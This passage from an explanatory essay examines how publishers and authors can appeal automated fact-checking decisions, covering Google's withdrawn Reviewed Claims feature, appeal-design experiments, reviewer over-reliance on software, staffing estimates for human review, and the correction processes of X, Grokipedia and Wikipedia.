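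Several publishers took their complaints to the public instead. Most of the articles Lurie and Mustafaraj studied accused Google of bias against conservatives. Of the 59 sites with the feature, 31 leaned right, 14 leaned left and 14 published conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or fake news. The imbalance doesn't prove bias, because the sample wasn't balanced and right-leaning sites may have published more claims that fact-checkers had examined. But Google had not explained how it chose publishers, so its critics couldn't test the accusation properly.

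Google removed some matches after the complaints and then withdrew the whole feature, saying it couldn't deliver the quality it wanted. This ended the errors, but readers also lost the correct matches. In 2025 Google retired ClaimReview, a separate programme that highlighted fact-checks in search results, according to Poynter (2025).

### What an appeal could have settled

Lurie's *Considering Contestability in Automated Fact-Checking Systems* sorts the publishers' complaints into five kinds, each about a different decision by Google or its software.

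| Complaint | Decision in dispute | Could an appeal settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| The fact-check had not rated the claim false | Which ratings to display | Only if Google changed its rule |
| The article was satire | Whether the article made a serious claim | Yes |
| The fact-check assessed a different claim | Whether the claims matched | Yes |
| The fact-check concerned a minor detail | Which claims in the article to pick out | Only with a rule about passing mentions |
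| The article just reported facts and made no broader claim | What the article implied | Probably not |

The third complaint is the easiest to settle. According to Breitbart, the fact-check concerned a report that an illegal immigrant had been charged with starting a California wildfire, but the site's own article said that police had arrested him on suspicion of arson. A reviewer could read both texts and decide in a few minutes.

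Lurie thinks a robust appeals process could resolve every complaint except the fifth, but that seems too optimistic for the first and fourth. Google's rules allowed it to display fact-checks with any rating, including true, so an appeal based on the first complaint would fail even though readers might take the panel for a list of falsehoods. In an example of the fourth, the *Federalist*, another conservative site, complained about a match based on a name that appeared once in one article. A reviewer could decide that case, but without a rule about passing mentions, the next reviewer might decide a similar case the opposite way.

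The fifth complaint is harder because it concerns what an article implies. The *Daily Caller* reported that Robert Mueller, who was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, had hired a Clinton donor. Google attached a fact-check of the claim that his staff were "all Hillary Clinton supporters", which the article hadn't said. But the article did quote the politician Newt Gingrich questioning the investigation's independence because of such hires, and the fact-check explained why donations didn't show bias. The fact-check's relevance depends on whether a match requires the same claim or only the same argument. Google removed the match without saying which, so other publishers learned nothing from the result.

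Lurie proposes that software for selecting claims to check should show which features led to each choice, let fact-checkers adjust their weights, and give fact-checkers an easy way to disagree. These tools would help fact-checkers, but she suggests that publishers and readers may have more at stake. For claim matching, she proposes an appeal against the match itself, modeled on a Google experiment that let people report a particular item in a panel. Reporting a particular item is better than using a general feedback form because the reviewer knows what the objection is about, but somebody still has to read the report and act on it.

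Lurie also asks whether stronger appeals might reduce trust in fact-checkers. Most people don't seem to know that fact-checkers correct their work, so publicising reversals could make errors look more common. Stronger appeals could also increase trust. Shin argues in *Legible Machines, Contestable Truths* that automated verification gains legitimacy when people can challenge its results as well as understand them. This evidence doesn't settle the question. A fall in trust isn't always bad, since a reader who believed every Reviewed Claims match was relevant trusted the feature too much. A useful experiment would test whether visible corrections lower trust in wrong verdicts more than in right ones.

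### Experiments on appeals

*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several appeal designs with having no appeal. None of the designs made people consider an automated decision fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made them feel more in control. In their appeals, people disputed the decision but also questioned the goals of moderation, the use of automation and the system's consistency.

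The scenarios were hypothetical, and participants' appeals couldn't change the outcome, which always went against them. The result suggests a better form doesn't make losing feel fairer. It doesn't show how people would react to a successful appeal, or whether any of the designs would correct more errors.

For the 2021 study, Vaccaro and a partly different team held nine workshops with 33 people. They recruited racial minorities, LGBTQ+ people and artists because moderation had harmed these groups. In their designs, the participants asked for more representation, better communication and more compassion. Workshops can reveal problems that designers have overlooked, such as an artist's fear of losing the account that brings in work. But the participants didn't test a working system, so the workshops can't show whether the proposals would make decisions more accurate.

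*AppealMod* (Atreja, Im and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 trial of appeals that could overturn a ban from r/pics, a Reddit community with more than 29 million members. The researchers studied 880 people who appealed, randomly assigning 438 to the usual process and 442 to one that required a form before volunteer moderators saw the appeal. The form asked about the user's past behaviour and the community's rules. People who completed it took a median of just under five minutes.

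| | Usual process | Form required |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals submitted | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Share of visible appeals that got a reply | 60% | 80% |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form saved moderators a lot of work and spared them most of the abuse. They granted a similar share of appeals with the form (9.5%) and without it (11.0%), and people whose first message suggested a strong case were more likely to finish the form. However, the trial can't rule out a serious loss of deserving appeals. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 2.6 percentage points in favour of the form to 5.5 points against it, so the form could have prevented as many as half of the successful appeals. Atreja and colleagues also warn that people writing in a second language may have found the form harder.

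The trial didn't measure whether the moderators' decisions were right. The moderators wanted to see that a user understood the rules and would follow them, which makes sense for a ban. But the pharmacist's attitude has no bearing on whether the recall happened. A form for factual disputes should instead ask which statement the platform got wrong, whether the fact-check covers the same claim, and what evidence supports the objection. These questions would help many honest authors, since Vaccaro's earlier study found that people often don't know what to write in an appeal. But this form might not deter liars as well as the trial's form deterred angry users, because someone who earns money from a hoax may be more willing to spend five minutes on an appeal than a busy pharmacist is.

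### Reviewers who defer to the machine

A human reviewer may simply agree with the software. Lurie cites an experiment in which people used sliders to state their confidence in an automated fact-checker's results, and these ratings changed its output. They still trusted its original predictions too much. An experiment described earlier found similar over-reliance among people who received a language model's explanation. Neither experiment involved trained reviewers deciding appeals, who may do better, or may do worse if they have a quota, because agreeing with the machine is usually the fastest way to close a case.

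In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect from them. He argues that requiring human oversight can also make a flawed algorithm seem safe and let its makers and users avoid responsibility for the harm it causes. He would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that any human oversight works. The public could then review that case before the agency adopted the system.

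Green's argument applies most strongly to a moderator who confirms flags without hearing from the author. An appeal is more promising, but only if the reviewer considers the author's evidence before accepting the machine's verdict.

Blind review is one way to encourage this. The reviewer would see the post, the old fact-check and the recall notice, but not the label or the software's confidence score. Reviewers could still infer from the appeal that the platform had ruled against the author. To hide this, the platform could mix appealed posts with posts it had accepted. If one case in five were an accepted post, reviewers would need 25% more time to decide the same number of appeals.

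The reviewer could also write down her reason before seeing the software's verdict. She might write, "The post concerns this year's recall, and the fact-check concerns a hoax from 2021." She could change her mind after seeing the verdict, but she would have to explain the change. She would still see useful warnings from the software, such as a sign that somebody has forged the recall notice. But this process takes longer, and a reviewer could learn to write a vague reason that fits either verdict.

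A platform can test whether these methods work by giving reviewers cases with known answers. Suppose reviewers correct 80 of 100 planted errors when they can't see the machine's verdict, but only 50 when they can. Showing the verdict has then made them miss 30 more errors. The test should also include correct verdicts, since a reviewer who reversed every verdict would correct all 100 errors. Publishing the results would provide the kind of evidence Green asks for.

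### How many reviewers a platform needs

A platform can also send uncertain cases to people without waiting for an appeal. Suppose it makes 100,000 verdicts a day and refers the 5% with the lowest confidence scores. At six minutes each, those 5,000 cases take 500 hours. If each reviewer spends seven hours a day on cases, the platform needs about 72 reviewers on duty every day. That number doesn't allow for holidays, training, managers or second opinions.

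Sixty reviewers could handle 4,200 of the 5,000 cases that arrive each day, leaving 800 behind. After 30 days, 24,000 cases would be waiting, nearly six days of work for the whole team. If reviewers had to write their reasons first, each case might take nine minutes, and the platform would need 108 reviewers to keep up.

The platform refers a case to human reviewers when the software's confidence falls below a threshold. A higher threshold sends them more cases, and more of those are easy ones that the software probably got right. In this invented example, the software is wrong on 40% of the least certain 5% of verdicts, 25% of the next 5%, 12% of the next 10% and 5% of the rest. Reviewers correct 80% of the wrong verdicts they see but reverse 6% of the right ones.

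| Share of verdicts referred | Hours a day | Reviewers needed | Wrong verdicts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8,450 |
| 5% | 500 | 72 | 7,030 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 143 | 6,255 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 286 | 5,823 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 1,429 | 7,183 |

The first 500 hours of review prevent 1,420 wrong verdicts, and the next 500 prevent only 775. Reviewing every case leaves more errors than reviewing 20% of them, because reviewers would change so many correct verdicts to wrong ones in the easy cases. The best threshold therefore depends on the reviewers' accuracy as well as the budget. Referral also delays verdicts, and in an emergency the delay may matter more than a small gain in accuracy.

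Even with 20% referred, the software makes 4,000 errors among the verdicts it is confident about, and no reviewer sees them. The pharmacist's case may be one of these, since a post about the same brand of syrup could look very similar to the old hoax. Only an appeal or a random check would bring these errors to a person's attention. If 1,000 authors appealed each day, six-minute reviews would take another 100 hours a day, or about 15 more reviewers. Reviewing appeals may be a better use of time than checking easy verdicts, because some authors will supply evidence that the software never had.

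### X, Grokipedia and Wikipedia

On X, the author of a post with a Community Note can request additional review if they don't think the note adds important context. X says its own teams can't edit notes, so contributors' ratings normally have to change the result. Its help page doesn't explain what evidence an author can submit. Meta offers a similar review for authors who consider a note unhelpful or irrelevant.

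More ratings could correct the result if a few unrepresentative people had approved a note. They are less likely to help if both political camps believe the note's error, because the second review would use the same test of helpfulness as the first.

Grokipedia is an online encyclopedia that xAI launched in October 2025, with articles written by Grok. Readers can suggest edits, and when xAI introduced the present process in late 2025, Grok decided which to accept. This may work well for an obvious mistake, such as a wrong date when the reader supplies a reliable source. It is a weak safeguard when Grok misunderstood the evidence the first time, because it may do so again. It also gives no protection against an instruction from xAI that affects both the article and the review. Human reviewers could make the same mistakes, but they would be more independent of the system that wrote the article.

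Wikipedia lets people discuss disputed text in public. Anyone can edit most articles, and editors can restore an earlier version from an article's history. If editors disagree, they can argue on the article's talk page, cite published sources and ask others to join. No single editor normally has the final say, and later readers can see what changed and how people defended it.

| | X's additional review | Grokipedia's suggested edits | Wikipedia's discussion |
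|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what decides | Contributors' ratings | Grok, as introduced in late 2025 | Editors, usually by agreement |
| What the objector has to show | That the note doesn't deserve its helpful rating | That the edit is right in Grok's judgement | That published sources support the change |
| Main weakness | Raters can share a mistake | The same model writes and reviews | Discussion is slow and favours persistent people |

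Wikipedia gives objectors the most information about why an objection failed and the easiest way to involve people who didn't write the disputed text. But newcomers may struggle with its rules, and because of the conflict of interest, people are supposed to request changes to articles about themselves rather than make them directly. A true claim can also be rejected if no reliable publication has reported it. Even after editors correct an article, search engines and chatbots may keep repeating the old version.

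Public discussion would be far too slow for 100,000 verdicts a day, but a platform could use it for the much smaller number of stored fact-checks that software applies to many posts. Fact-checkers, authors and outside experts could argue over the evidence for each one, with a public record of any changes. An employee could handle complaints about bad matches, such as the pharmacist's, without waiting for that discussion to finish.
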